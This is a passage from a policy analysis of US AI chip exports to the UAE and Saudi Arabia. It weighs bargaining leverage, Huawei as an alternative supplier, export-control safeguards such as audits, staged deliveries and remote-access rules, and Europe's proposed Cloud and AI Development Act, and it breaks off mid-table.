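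Nvidia also depends on its customers, but not on any one Gulf buyer. Other companies would probably buy most of the chips a Gulf buyer gave up, at least while demand exceeds supply. If the AI boom ended and Nvidia had unsold chips, the Gulf states' money would give them much more leverage over the company, but they would still have to persuade the US government to allow the sale.

### Huawei as an alternative

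The Chinese company Huawei designs the only AI chips that might give a Gulf state a large supply outside US control. Its main difficulty has been production. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC made about 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2024. Public reporting in 2025 suggested that SMIC would make about 300,000 that year, along with 100,000 of the newer 910C, according to Just Security.

The UAE's reported ceiling of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year was larger than Huawei's entire projected output, and each Huawei chip was less powerful than an Nvidia one. Chinese companies needed nearly all of Huawei's chips themselves. In May 2025, Malaysia announced the first installation of Huawei's AI chips outside China, an order for 3,000 chips.

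These production figures are more than a year old, and China is spending heavily to increase output. Egan puts the investment through its main state chip fund at close to $100 billion. US controls on chipmaking machines are meant to slow this expansion. If they fail, the host's outside option in the invented example would be worth more at every stage, most of all when old chips need replacing, because a host that has already built the data center and power supply needs only a supplier whose chips are good enough.

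CSIS calls China a "viable alternative" for Gulf AI projects because China doesn't tightly control chip exports and leads in open-source models. China is a viable alternative for a modest government service, but much less so for a 5-gigawatt campus. Switching would also mean rewriting software and retraining engineers who know Nvidia's tools. A host could do this far more easily for one or two applications than for a whole cloud, so a small Chinese system is more useful as a backup than as a replacement.

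Both Gulf states have kept some Chinese options open. Huawei has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since September 2023, and the state oil company Aramco has put models from China's DeepSeek in its data centers. G42 removed Huawei's chips from its own data centers, but the UAE has continued to work with China on 5G networks and drones. These ties are easy to maintain and make the threat to turn to China slightly more believable, but too many of them could make Washington withhold the better chips.

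### Who would lose more from a break?

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that Washington has more leverage because only the US can supply the best chips at scale. It recommends using this advantage to demand that Gulf states limit investment in Chinese AI companies, replace Chinese cloud services with American ones, and fund US cloud projects in poorer countries, modeled on an existing Microsoft and G42 project in Kenya.

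The concessions Washington has won so far only partly support this argument. G42 gave up its Chinese investments under US pressure, which helped it win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft in 2024. But the Chinese investments went to another fund controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42, so he kept control of them. Concessions like this are easier to win when the host gives up very little. In 2025, Abu Dhabi's main platform for government services still used a cloud from China's Tencent.

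CSIS expects the United States to depend on the Gulf too. It predicts that computing will "bind Washington to the Gulf much more tightly" than official US strategy admits, because American companies will need the region's energy, money and sites. CSIS compares computing with oil, but the comparison is weak because oil companies have to go where the oil is, while an AI developer can copy its models to another continent and run them wherever it finds enough chips. CSIS itself notes that computing has no single geographic point that one country could capture.

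The prediction could still come true. In 2025, an unnamed US official suggested that the world's most powerful AI training site in 2029 might be in the UAE. If that happened, and spare chips remained scarce elsewhere, the US would have a strong reason to avoid a dispute with the UAE. It doesn't have that reason yet because so little capacity is running there today. The US has other interests in the Gulf, such as military bases and the world oil price, but it had those before it exported any AI chips.

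Soliman thinks mutual ties will keep the largest American cloud companies and the Gulf working together. Before the November elections, he told EnterpriseAM that there was "a genuine lock-in effect" between them and that he didn't expect a complete reversal even if Democrats won the House. Democrats have since won it, so the new Congress will test his view. He is also a director at McLarty Associates, a firm that advises companies on international business.

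Mutual ties make a full cutoff or a seizure unlikely, since either would hurt everyone involved. They give much less protection against smaller measures. An American official can leave a licence application unanswered for three months, and an Emirati official can have a US company's rent raised, without either government ending the deal. Nye argued that economic ties also give a state less reason to launch a cyberattack on a rival, because the attack would hurt its own economy too. But such ties restrain a government only if the people who decide expect to bear some of the harm. The June 2026 order to Anthropic went ahead even though it hurt allies with much deeper ties to the US than the UAE has.

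Lawfare's judgment is most accurate now, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia have received only a small part of the chips they want. It will become less accurate as more gigawatts of computing capacity come online. The judgment also assumes that Washington will use its leverage for strategic goals, which depends on who is negotiating and what they stand to gain.

### Whose interests the leverage serves

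Shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, representatives of Sheikh Tahnoon paid $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company led by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. EnterpriseAM names the buyer as Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company. Four months after the inauguration, the UAE reached its agreement with Washington on AI chips, and the main Emirati beneficiary was G42, which Tahnoon controls.

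World Liberty also issued the stablecoin that MGX used for its $2 billion investment in Binance. The issuer of a stablecoin normally invests the dollars that back it and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the coins stayed in circulation. That is a large benefit but far smaller than a $2 billion investment, so Phenomenal World overstates what the company received when it describes the $2 billion as a commitment to the Trump and Witkoff families' company.

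The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the World Liberty deal shaped the chip approvals, and before the elections they promised to investigate if they won control of Congress. They will be able to do so in the House from January.

The order of events doesn't prove that the payments influenced the decisions. On the same day in November 2025, the Commerce Department gave Saudi Arabia's Humain and G42 the same allowance, which is hard to explain by Emirati payments. The July 2026 rule favoured only the UAE, but the UAE also had closer defence ties with Washington and a US export control officer on its territory. The political economist June Park mentions both as possible reasons for the gap between the two countries. None of this rules out influence, and an investigation could produce better evidence than the dates alone.

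The conflict of interest can weaken the exporter's leverage even without a corrupt bargain. Suppose the exporter's negotiators in the invented example would personally lose money if talks failed. They might act as if their country's outside option before construction were 20 instead of 30. The exporter's share would then fall from 60 to 55, and the host would gain 5 points at the expense of the American public. This could happen without the negotiators breaking any law or noticing that they had become less willing to walk away.

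Companies can have a similar effect. Just Security writes that the largest AI and chip companies persuaded the government that its interests match theirs. The companies don't always agree with each other. Musk reportedly opposed the UAE deal because he thought it favoured OpenAI over his own company, xAI. A chip maker wants to sell more chips, a developer wants computing power before its rivals get it, and officials may want the host to cut its ties with China. If the government puts the companies' wishes first, it may use its leverage to speed up sales and gain little for national security.

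Abu Dhabi also takes a risk if it relies on personal ties. They might make a cutoff less likely while Trump is in office, but they could make the next administration more suspicious of everything he approved. A business stake wouldn't protect G42's chip supply if a later president saw it as evidence against the deal.

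## Conditions that limit a host's freedom to turn hostile

A host that wants more chips has less reason to keep to the deal when Washington is unlikely to discover a breach. The exporter can attach conditions that make a breach harder, easier to detect or more expensive. Most existing conditions aim to stop China from using the chips and do much less to restrain the host government itself.

### The Microsoft–G42 agreement

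The best-known conditions date from 2024, when Microsoft took its $1.5 billion stake in G42. According to War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), besides moving to Azure, G42 accepted an American board member and deeper audits, and the deal pushed it to cut its ties with Huawei. The US export approval for the chips at the Microsoft-run site added a rule that kept out staff from embargoed countries and from organisations on US restricted lists.

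Each of these terms works differently. US operation keeps the administrator accounts with Microsoft, so G42 can't secretly rent out Microsoft's chips.

A seat on G42's board mainly gives Microsoft information. One director can read board papers and object to a decision but can't block it. Majority American ownership would constrain the UAE much more. US courts could punish the owners for a breach, and if the UAE seized the site, it would be taking property from Americans instead of from its own company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to Just Security.

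Staff vetting prevents some theft, because the operator can turn away a technician with links to a Chinese military supplier. It offers almost no protection against the host government, which can pressure an Emirati employee who has passed every check.

The July 2026 rule did not change the contract between Microsoft and G42, but it may have ended the licence conditions. Under the export regulations, licence conditions generally end once the same goods no longer need a licence, and Microsoft can now send chips to its UAE sites without one. The staff rule therefore probably applies now only if the contract or Microsoft's own policy also includes it.

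Trump has also cast doubt on whether US companies will keep running sites abroad. On 20 November 2026, he said he would not allow them to build data centers outside the country, according to The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026). The White House didn't explain how a ban would work, and Trump said he hadn't discussed it with his cabinet. If he imposed a ban, Gulf governments would probably run more of their data centers themselves, and Washington would lose the safeguard that gives it the most information about how the chips are used.

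### Audits and inspections

The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain came with "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but the Commerce Department has not published them. A reporting requirement usually makes the buyer list its chips, their locations and their users. Unless someone checks the list, its accuracy depends on the buyer's honesty.

The job of the US export control officer in the UAE includes checking whether goods are at the location listed in the paperwork. The officer can visit a data center to do this, but needs cooperation from the host government, which could delay the visit or refuse a visa. June Park told EnterpriseAM it was unclear whether Humain has a similar arrangement.

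Inspectors don't have to check every chip. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 chips, or 2%, are missing. An inspector who picks *n* serial numbers at random from the manufacturer's list finds at least one missing chip with this probability:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.98^*n*

With 149 chips, the chance reaches 95%. The inspector has to choose the numbers on the day, so nobody can bring missing chips back in time. The inspector must also verify each chip's identity electronically, because reading labels isn't enough, as the alleged label-swapping in the Super Micro case suggests. The method can't detect a forbidden customer using the chips over a network, since every chip is still in its rack.

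An audit leads to punishment only if officials act on it. Commerce agents spent months investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times investigation described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, after the scandal around Jensen Huang had become public, it added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

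Humain still has to meet the November 2025 conditions. G42 can buy new chips without meeting those conditions until April 2027, and they probably no longer apply to its first batch of chips either.

### The Validated End User programme and its caps

In 2024 BIS created the Data Center Validated End User programme. Once BIS had vetted a data center and the operator had accepted security and reporting conditions, suppliers could send chips there without a separate licence for each shipment.

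The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 split the programme into a "universal" version, for companies building in many countries, and a "national" one with a limit on chips for each country, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains. The regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, still contained these caps for universal users:

- at most 25% of a company's AI computing power outside a group of close US allies;
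- at most 7% in any single country outside that group;
- for US companies, at most 50% outside the United States.

A cap on the share of its computing power that a company can keep in one place limits how much it can lose there. Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts would hold about 250,000 H100 equivalents. A company that owned all of them would have needed about 3.6 million H100 equivalents in total to stay under a 7% cap, more than three times the computing power of Colossus 2.

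The caps had a large gap because they counted only chips that a company, its parents or its subsidiaries owned. If OpenAI rented chips that G42 owned, those chips would not have counted towards OpenAI's 7%. The caps also didn't limit how much a host could seize in total, since several companies could each put 7% of their computing with the same host.

BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, but the rule's legal status was unclear. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS's press release announcing non-enforcement was a "rule". The announcement couldn't formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress, according to Holland & Knight (2026). BIS resolved this in November by abolishing the data center programme and the caps. An older, general Validated End User programme remains, National Law Review reports.

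The July rule for the UAE also relies on a list of approved companies, but it has no such caps.

### Limits on renting chips to Chinese companies

Just Security warned in July that the new UAE rule had also removed limits on Chinese remote access, because those limits were licence conditions. BIS filled much of this gap on 19 November with its worldwide rule on remote access.

The rule requires a licence if a data center provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the combined processing performance of the chips) to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is roughly 0.3% of the first phase in Abu Dhabi. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the work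 between sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centers that share jobs and resources.

Suppliers must keep records of how the data center's operator checks who owns its customers. If the operator refuses to provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation, as Katten and WilmerHale explain. Operators may also need to know who their customers' customers are, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). For example, if a Dubai start-up rents chips to train a model for a company in Shenzhen, the operator may need to know about the Shenzhen company.

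The rule has no exception for data centers that US companies run. It exempts computing for systems that only rank or suggest products or content, such as a shopping site's recommendation system, if someone files a report with BIS.

The rule prevents forbidden rentals by operators that obey it, and the required records can help investigators catch some of those that don't. It does not limit how much of the computing power the Emirati government can use itself.

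#### Is the rule on firm legal ground?

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but this doesn't delay compliance. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case.

BIS's claims about the past are harder to defend. It argues that some of these rentals have been illegal since 2023, when it restricted exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as retroactive, because the 2023 text didn't expressly mention rented computing. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS's earlier advice on cloud computing had left such rentals uncontrolled. An operator that relied on this advice now has to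 decide whether to report itself, which could discourage the openness that customer checks depend on.

Congress could settle the question of BIS's authority by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS once supported. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). It stalled in the Senate and will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers pass it or add its provisions to another bill. Nvidia now supports giving the remote-access rules an explicit legal basis, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

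### The AI Overwatch Act

The defence bill may include such provisions through the AI Overwatch Act, which mainly restricts chip sales to China. Its content has changed since lawmakers introduced it.

As introduced in the U.S. Congress, the House bill creates a licence requirement and a category of "trusted United States person". According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*, a company in this category could place advanced chips abroad if it kept ownership and control of them, stayed out of countries of concern and met security and audit rules. Microsoft might qualify for its Abu Dhabi site, but G42 could not unless it became a US company.

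The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions on Weaponizable Advanced Technology* (2026) dates from 30 April. According to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), the version that Senator Jim Banks got into the Senate's defence bill would ban sales of the most advanced chips to countries of concern for 18 months. Before licensing weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the exports wouldn't enable unauthorised remote access. That condition covers exports to countries of concern and would not directly affect chips in the Gulf.

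Eastland reports that later drafts of the bill directly addressed overseas data centers, with provisions against Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips there. Senator Dave McCormick backed these provisions. She describes a sales ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues write that an updated version would permanently ban both sales and remote access. They may have seen different drafts, and Congress had not yet released the final text.

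A statutory ban on remote access would be harder to undo than the Diffusion Rule, which BIS suspended with a press release. A later administration would need Congress to repeal the ban.

| Arrangement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Still a private contract; its licence conditions have probably lapsed |
| Conditions on the November 2025 approvals | Bind Humain; no longer apply to G42's new purchases |
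| Data Center Validated End User programme | Abolished on 19 November 2026 |
| US export control officer in the UAE | Post still exists |
| Remote-access rule | In force worldwide; BIS's authority is in dispute |
| AI Overwatch Act | Not yet law |

### Keeping models and encryption keys abroad

An AI developer can prevent the theft of its best model weights by never sending them to the host country. That decision is now mostly the developer's. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed the Diffusion Rule's licence requirement for weights in November 2026, and the Commerce Department had already withdrawn its June order to Anthropic.

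But the local chips then have less useful work to do. A compromise is to run an older model on them, which would be worth little to a thief once open-weight models had caught up with it.

If the newest weights have to be on site, the developer can encrypt them and keep the key in another country. When a server starts, its chips use remote attestation to identify themselves to the developer's key server. If they pass, the key server releases a key that works only inside the chip's protected memory. War on the Rocks recommends such protected hardware for the most advanced models, with every access logged so that US auditors can review it.

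A host that seized the site would get encrypted files, and the developer would stop releasing keys. The machines already running would still hold usable weights in memory, so the host could keep them powered while specialists tried to extract the model. The arrangement does not protect the chips.

### Four deliveries of 25,000 chips

The exporter can also limit how many chips a host holds at any one time by delivering them in stages. Suppose a deal provides 100,000 chips, of which G42 gets a fifth, as in the reported UAE plan, and US companies own or rent the rest. The exporter can deliver all 100,000 at once, or 25,000 at a time with an audit before each delivery.

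| When the host seizes the site | US companies' chips it gains | Later deliveries cancelled | Its own share of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a single delivery | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first of four | 20,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| After the second | 40,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| After the third | 60,000 | 25,000 | 5,000 |
| After the fourth | 80,000 | 0 | 0 |

Staged delivery deters seizure most at the start. A host that seized the US companies' chips after the first delivery would gain 20,000 chips without vendor support and lose 15,000 new ones, plus the income from 60,000 more that US companies would have used. After the third delivery, it would gain 60,000 and lose only 5,000 of its own. The deterrent disappears after the last delivery unless the host expects another order. If its share of next year's chips were another 100,000, seizing 80,000 old ones would look like a bad trade.

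Giving the host a larger share would therefore make staged delivery a stronger deterrent. If G42 got half of the chips, it would gain 25,000 from a seizure after the second delivery and lose 25,000. But a larger share would also put more chips under the host's control, where they are easiest to divert.

Staging also helps against quiet diversion, because three of the four audits take place when chips are already on site. If each of those three audits had an independent 50% chance of finding a continuing diversion, the chance that at least one would find it would be 87.5%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a trick that fools the first inspector may also fool the next two.

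#### What the delay costs

Suppose the deliveries are three months apart. The second batch then arrives three months later than it would have in a single delivery, the third six months later and the fourth nine:

25,000 × (3 + 6 + 9) = 450,000 chip-months

This is 37.5% of the computing that 100,000 chips could do in the first year. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, the deal would earn about $1 billion less in that year. Some of that income would come later, because the last chips would also wear out later, but older chips usually earn less. US companies would bear most of the delay, since they would use four fifths of the chips.

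Staging costs much less if the data center isn't ready for all the chips anyway. 25,000 GB300s need about 50 megawatts by Epoch AI's figures, or about 70 by Just Security's estimate of 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts. If the site gains enough power for another 25,000 chips every three months, staging costs nothing as long as the audits finish on time. If each audit after the first batch adds a month, the loss is 150,000 chip-months, or about $330 million.

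Matching deliveries to the power supply is the cheapest way to split a deal into stages. But BIS can no longer use licences to impose stages on G42 or the listed US companies, because the July rule lets them import chips without limit. Nvidia or the US companies would have to write the stages into their contracts. For Saudi Arabia, the US government can still approve chips one batch at a time.

### Snapback clauses

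A snapback clause withdraws benefits automatically when a stated breach occurs. War on the Rocks proposes clauses that would reduce a host's computing quota if banned suppliers or staff became involved, and restore it only after someone had verified that the breach was fixed. No public document on the UAE or Saudi deals contains such a clause.

With an automatic penalty, the exporter doesn't have to decide, under diplomatic pressure, whether a breach is worth a quarrel. But some breaches are hard to prove. Both sides could easily agree that unpaid rent or a closed site had triggered the clause, but they might argue for months about whether a customer secretly belonged to a Chinese company. A snapback clause for diversion therefore needs an auditor whose findings both sides have agreed to accept. It also can withhold only benefits that the host hasn't yet received, such as future chips or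 software updates.

### Which safeguards work against which threat

Here, political pressure means that the host keeps to the deal on chips but uses rent, permits or electricity to get something else.

| Safeguard | Who enforces it | Open seizure | Quiet diversion | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US operation | US cloud company | Delays use of the chips | Prevents or detects much of it | Little effect |
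| US ownership | US courts, BIS | Punishes | Punishes | Little effect |
| Staff vetting | Operator | No effect | Prevents some theft by outsiders | No effect |
| Audits and inspections | US officials or auditors, with the host's consent | No effect | Detects missing chips | No effect |
| Customer checks | Operator and supplier | No effect | Detects some hidden tenants | No effect |
| Limits on remote access | BIS | No effect | Prevents legal rentals, punishes others | No effect |
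| Best weights kept abroad | Developer | Prevents their loss | Prevents their theft | Weakens the threat |
| Keys held abroad | Developer | Protects stored weights | Prevents copying of stored weights | Little effect |
| Staged deliveries | Exporting state or supplier | Reduces the gain, punishes | Punishes after an audit | Can punish |
| Caps on one country | Exporting state | Limits a company's loss | Little effect | Weakens the threat |
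| Snapback clause | Exporting state or supplier | Punishes | Punishes after proof | Punishes only if the clause covers it |

These conditions protect least against political pressure from the host. A host could raise the rent or delay a permit without breaking any export condition or failing a chip inspection. Spare computing capacity in other countries is the best protection, because a tenant that can move its work has less reason to give in. Long-term contracts on rent and electricity would also help.

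### Do strict conditions drive buyers to China?

The Semiconductor Industry Association made a version of this objection to the Diffusion Rule. SIA (2025) argued that the rule's country quotas covered many ordinary computing products, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster, and risked undermining American leadership. SIA has a commercial interest because its members sell the chips, but War on the Rocks, which favours strict safeguards, found a similar effect. When the Biden administration planned extra reporting for foreign cloud customers, Huawei's new cloud in Riyadh offered Saudi buyers a faster alternative. Some buyers leaned towards Huawei or used it as a bargaining tool, although no wave of departures was documented.

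The threat to leave is much weaker for a large AI cluster because of the limits on Chinese chip supply that Lawfare describes. BIS also warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere "risks violating" US export rules, according to Mondaq. A host that switched could therefore lose access to American chips before it had enough Chinese ones.

The objection is strongest against conditions that make an honest buyer wait or buy less, such as quotas and slow audits. Key storage and customer checks burden an honest buyer much less, so they are unlikely to affect which country it buys from. The UAE case also shows that generous terms don't guarantee that a country will distance itself from China. According to Just Security, the UAE seems to have made no new security commitments in return for the July rule and offered no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia.

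### Can outsiders judge secret conditions?

Governments have good reasons to keep some details private. A host that knew the date and method of an inspection could prepare for it, and a public plan of a site's security would help thieves. These reasons don't explain why the Commerce Department has kept all the terms of the Gulf approvals secret.

In January 2026, the department published its conditions for selling Nvidia's H200 to China. Among other things, Chinese shipments of a product may not exceed half of its US shipments, and the buyer has to screen out unauthorised remote users (Federal Register, 2026). Outsiders can debate whether these conditions are strict enough, but they can't do so for G42 or Humain, and they can't tell whether G42's good conduct helped to earn the July upgrade.

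Congress can obtain more information than the public can. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records showing that the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 150,000 for Tencent. Lau and colleagues report that none had shipped by then. A similar release for the Gulf could give the number of chips, the conditions, audit dates and any penalties without revealing how inspectors work.

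### Digital embassies

Export conditions leave the host's courts and police with full authority over the building. A digital embassy would narrow that authority. The host agrees, usually by treaty, that another state will control all or part of a data center and that host officials will enter only with that state's permission.

The main example is Estonia's backup site in Luxembourg, which is meant to keep the Estonian state functioning if it loses its data centers at home. If Luxembourg's officials entered without Estonia's permission, they would break a promise to another government, not just search a company's premises. Luxembourg could still cut the electricity, but Estonia would lose only a backup.

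A US digital embassy in Abu Dhabi would be much harder to arrange than the one in Luxembourg, which holds one friendly state's records. A data hall in Abu Dhabi would serve private companies and their customers worldwide, and the UAE would have to give up the right to investigate crimes on those machines. Jesse Marks, a consultant, told EnterpriseAM that it is "a big ask" for a country to accept sensitive computing on its territory that it can't see.

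A narrower treaty would be more realistic. It could protect one room containing the encryption keys and the newest model weights, and leave the rest of the campus under ordinary Emirati law. An Emirati court could then still seize the chips in a commercial dispute, but it couldn't lawfully order staff to hand over a model.

The UAE may have its own reason to agree. Marks says the Emiratis have been "at the forefront" of discussions about digital embassies, and the strikes of March 2026 showed why a Gulf government might want its records on another continent. Yasir Atalan of CSIS thinks moving government data abroad will depend on reciprocity. The United States could offer the UAE a protected site on American soil in exchange for one in Abu Dhabi. Each government would then have a reason not to be the first to enter the other's site by force, because its own site would be in the other's territory.

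## Safeguards that limit the exporter's power to cut off a partner

A pair of digital embassies would restrain both the exporter and the host, but only inside the rooms they cover. A host that relies on American chips, cloud software and AI models also wants some assurance that Washington won't withdraw them over an unrelated dispute. Giving that assurance may benefit Washington too, because a buyer that fears a cutoff spends money on becoming less dependent on the supplier.

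### How much a promise can change

Suppose a host would lose 200 in a cutoff, and a backup system from a non-US supplier would reduce that loss to 80. The backup costs 10 and saves 120 if the cutoff happens, so the host should buy it if the host thinks the chance of a cutoff is above 10 ÷ 120, or about 8.3%.

Now suppose the exporter promises not to cut the host off, and the host thinks there is a probability *r* that the exporter would keep its word when it mattered. If the host originally put the chance of a cutoff at *q*, the promise reduces it:

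chance of a cutoff after the promise = *q* × (1 − *r*)

With *q* at 10%, the host stops wanting the backup once *r* is above 17%, so even a doubtful promise helps. If the exporter has just cut off somebody else and *q* has risen to 30%, *r* has to be above 72% for the same effect. A promise therefore works best before the exporter has frightened its customers. These numbers are invented. Governments also build their own systems to help local industry, and no promise will change that motive.

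A government can revoke its own promise of restraint. In the US, the powers to cut off a partner come from permanent laws on sanctions and exports, but a promise to use them sparingly usually appears in an executive order or a press statement, which a president can withdraw overnight. Chavez calls this mismatch "permanent power, temporary restraint". Donald Trump, for example, revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office.

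*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Stanford FSI workshop memo, reports that other countries often don't see the US as a credible long-term partner. The workshop was held five days after the June 2026 order to Anthropic. The memo argues that without trust, mutual leverage matters more than assurances.

### What a buyer can do for itself

A buyer can take several precautions without Washington's agreement, though each one answers only some kinds of cutoff.

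| Precaution | What it protects against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from several suppliers | One company's refusal or shortage | A US export ban that covers all of them |
| Open-weight models stored on site | Withdrawal of a closed model | Loss of the cloud they run on; weaker performance |
| A stock of spare parts | The end of repairs, for a time | No new chips |
| A local operator | A foreign company closing accounts | Chip supply and updates; sanctions on the operator |
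| Encryption keys held by the customer | Foreign access to stored data | Every kind of cutoff |
| The vendor's code in escrow | A vendor that has to stop service | Later updates; engineers who know the code |
| A backup site abroad | Damage or a shutdown at home | An order to a cloud company that runs both sites |
| Energy, minerals or capital the exporter needs | Any cutoff, if the threat deters it | Exporters can find other sources |

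Spare parts are a good precaution against the slow effects of an export ban. If 9% of a cluster's chips fail each year and can't be repaired, a reserve of 10%, the share that IBM kept for its Vela cluster, would replace the losses for about 13 months. At a failure rate of 3%, it would last more than three years. That would give the governments a long time to settle a dispute, although the cluster would still fall behind newer ones.

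Encryption keys can protect a customer's data from disclosure, but they can't keep a service running if the provider closes the customer's account. Chavez distinguishes the US government's "kill switch" from its "long arm", the power to demand data that a US company holds abroad. Microsoft reported that it had to hand over content belonging to a European business customer in the second half of 2025. When the customer alone holds the key, the company can hand over only encrypted files. This protection is weaker while a service is processing the data.

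A backup site abroad protects against a cutoff only if a different provider runs it. If a ministry uses Microsoft's cloud in Abu Dhabi and keeps its backup in Microsoft's cloud in Frankfurt, the backup would survive a drone strike on the Abu Dhabi site, but an order to Microsoft could cut off both.

Smaller countries could share a reserve of computing power. In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) propose that groups of countries pool enough to keep critical services running during a disruption. They accept that the pool would still depend on American or Chinese technology, but claim it would make the dependence "reversible rather than absolute", because a country with a fallback can negotiate to restore access instead of pleading for it. That is plausible even if the pool consists of Nvidia chips, since installed chips keep running after an export ban.

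Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend pooling, along with negotiated access guarantees and local control over running models. They think almost no country can afford to train frontier models, because the cost of staying at the frontier rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. But a pool's members would have to agree on whose hospitals come first in a crisis, and according to the Stanford memo, Washington would offer individual members separate deals if it saw an independent group as a threat.

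#### Threatening to retaliate

China has used minerals as counter-leverage. According to García-Herrero and Dutta, in 2025 it extended its export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, and required licences even for some foreign products containing traces of Chinese material. The UAE has energy and capital instead. These resources are useful in negotiations, but the Stanford memo warns that such leverage may work only once, because the other side starts looking for new sources as soon as it feels threatened.

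"We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said in May 2026. His government wanted more chips, which gave him a reason to say so, and its remaining work with China on 5G suggests it is a little more cautious than he claimed. But a buyer that really had no fallback would depend heavily on Washington's promises.

### Europe's Cloud and AI Development Act

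On 3 June 2026, nine days before the order to Anthropic, the European Commission proposed reducing the risk through a law on which cloud companies may serve public bodies. Its *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) reports that EU providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022, and that three non-EU companies now control over 70%.

The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act would create four "Union assurance levels". Almost every cloud company that serves the public sector would have to meet level 1. Governments would assess which activities need a higher level, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026). The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026).

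| Level | Main requirements | Could a US-owned company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company, equipment and customer data in the EU | Yes |
| 2 | Staff in the EU, independent audit, measures to prevent foreign disruption or sanctions, a plan for replacing foreign software | Possibly, but hard to prove |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, staff who are EU citizens | Only if the Commission approves its home country |
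| 4 | No foreign control over the software's development | No |

Level 2 requires a foreign-owned company to show that it has prevented its home government from disrupting the service. An American-owned company can make disruption harder, but it can hardly show that US law will never apply to its parent. William Fry's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* concludes that a provider's chances of qualifying depend more on its corporate structure and home jurisdiction than on its engineering.

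The exception at level 3 is narrow too. To approve a country, the Commission would have to find that the country has no measures to compel a cloud company to disrupt service or to apply sanctions that EU or national law doesn't accept. The US has measures of both kinds. Eurosmart (2026), a digital security industry association, wants to remove the exception and reserve level 3 for companies free of foreign control.

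The annex also excludes hardware from the criteria for the levels, so a level 4 cloud could run on American processors, and a US export ban could cut off its supply of new ones. Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026) notes that the EU depends almost entirely on the US and Asia for the most advanced chips, including AI chips.

Level 4 may create a problem for AI services because it bans foreign control over the development of software components, and Nvidia chips can't work without Nvidia's driver, which is software. A strict auditor could therefore reject any cluster of Nvidia chips. If auditors ignored the driver, they would exempt one of the components that Europe can least easily replace.

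The Act is not yet law. The two members of the European Parliament responsible for it presented their draft report on 11 November 2026, and votes are provisionally planned for mid-March 2027 in committee and April in the full Parliament, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The Parliament and the member states' governments then have to agree on a text. Under the proposal, the rules would apply one year after the Act enters into force, so they can't apply before about mid-2028.

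The draft report would also extend the rules to private companies in critical sectors such as energy and transport, but only for activities that essential services depend on (techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*). The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the Act, while its critics, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. Excluding companies under US control would limit US leverage and also help their European rivals.

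### Sovereign clouds under a US order

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell "sovereign" clouds to customers who worry about being cut off, for example if the US government ordered all three companies to stop serving a European energy ministry.

| Company | What it offers | What the order would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A separately governed European cloud, run by EU residents and later only by EU citizens | Amazon has to tell its European business to close the account; local staff have to carry this out |
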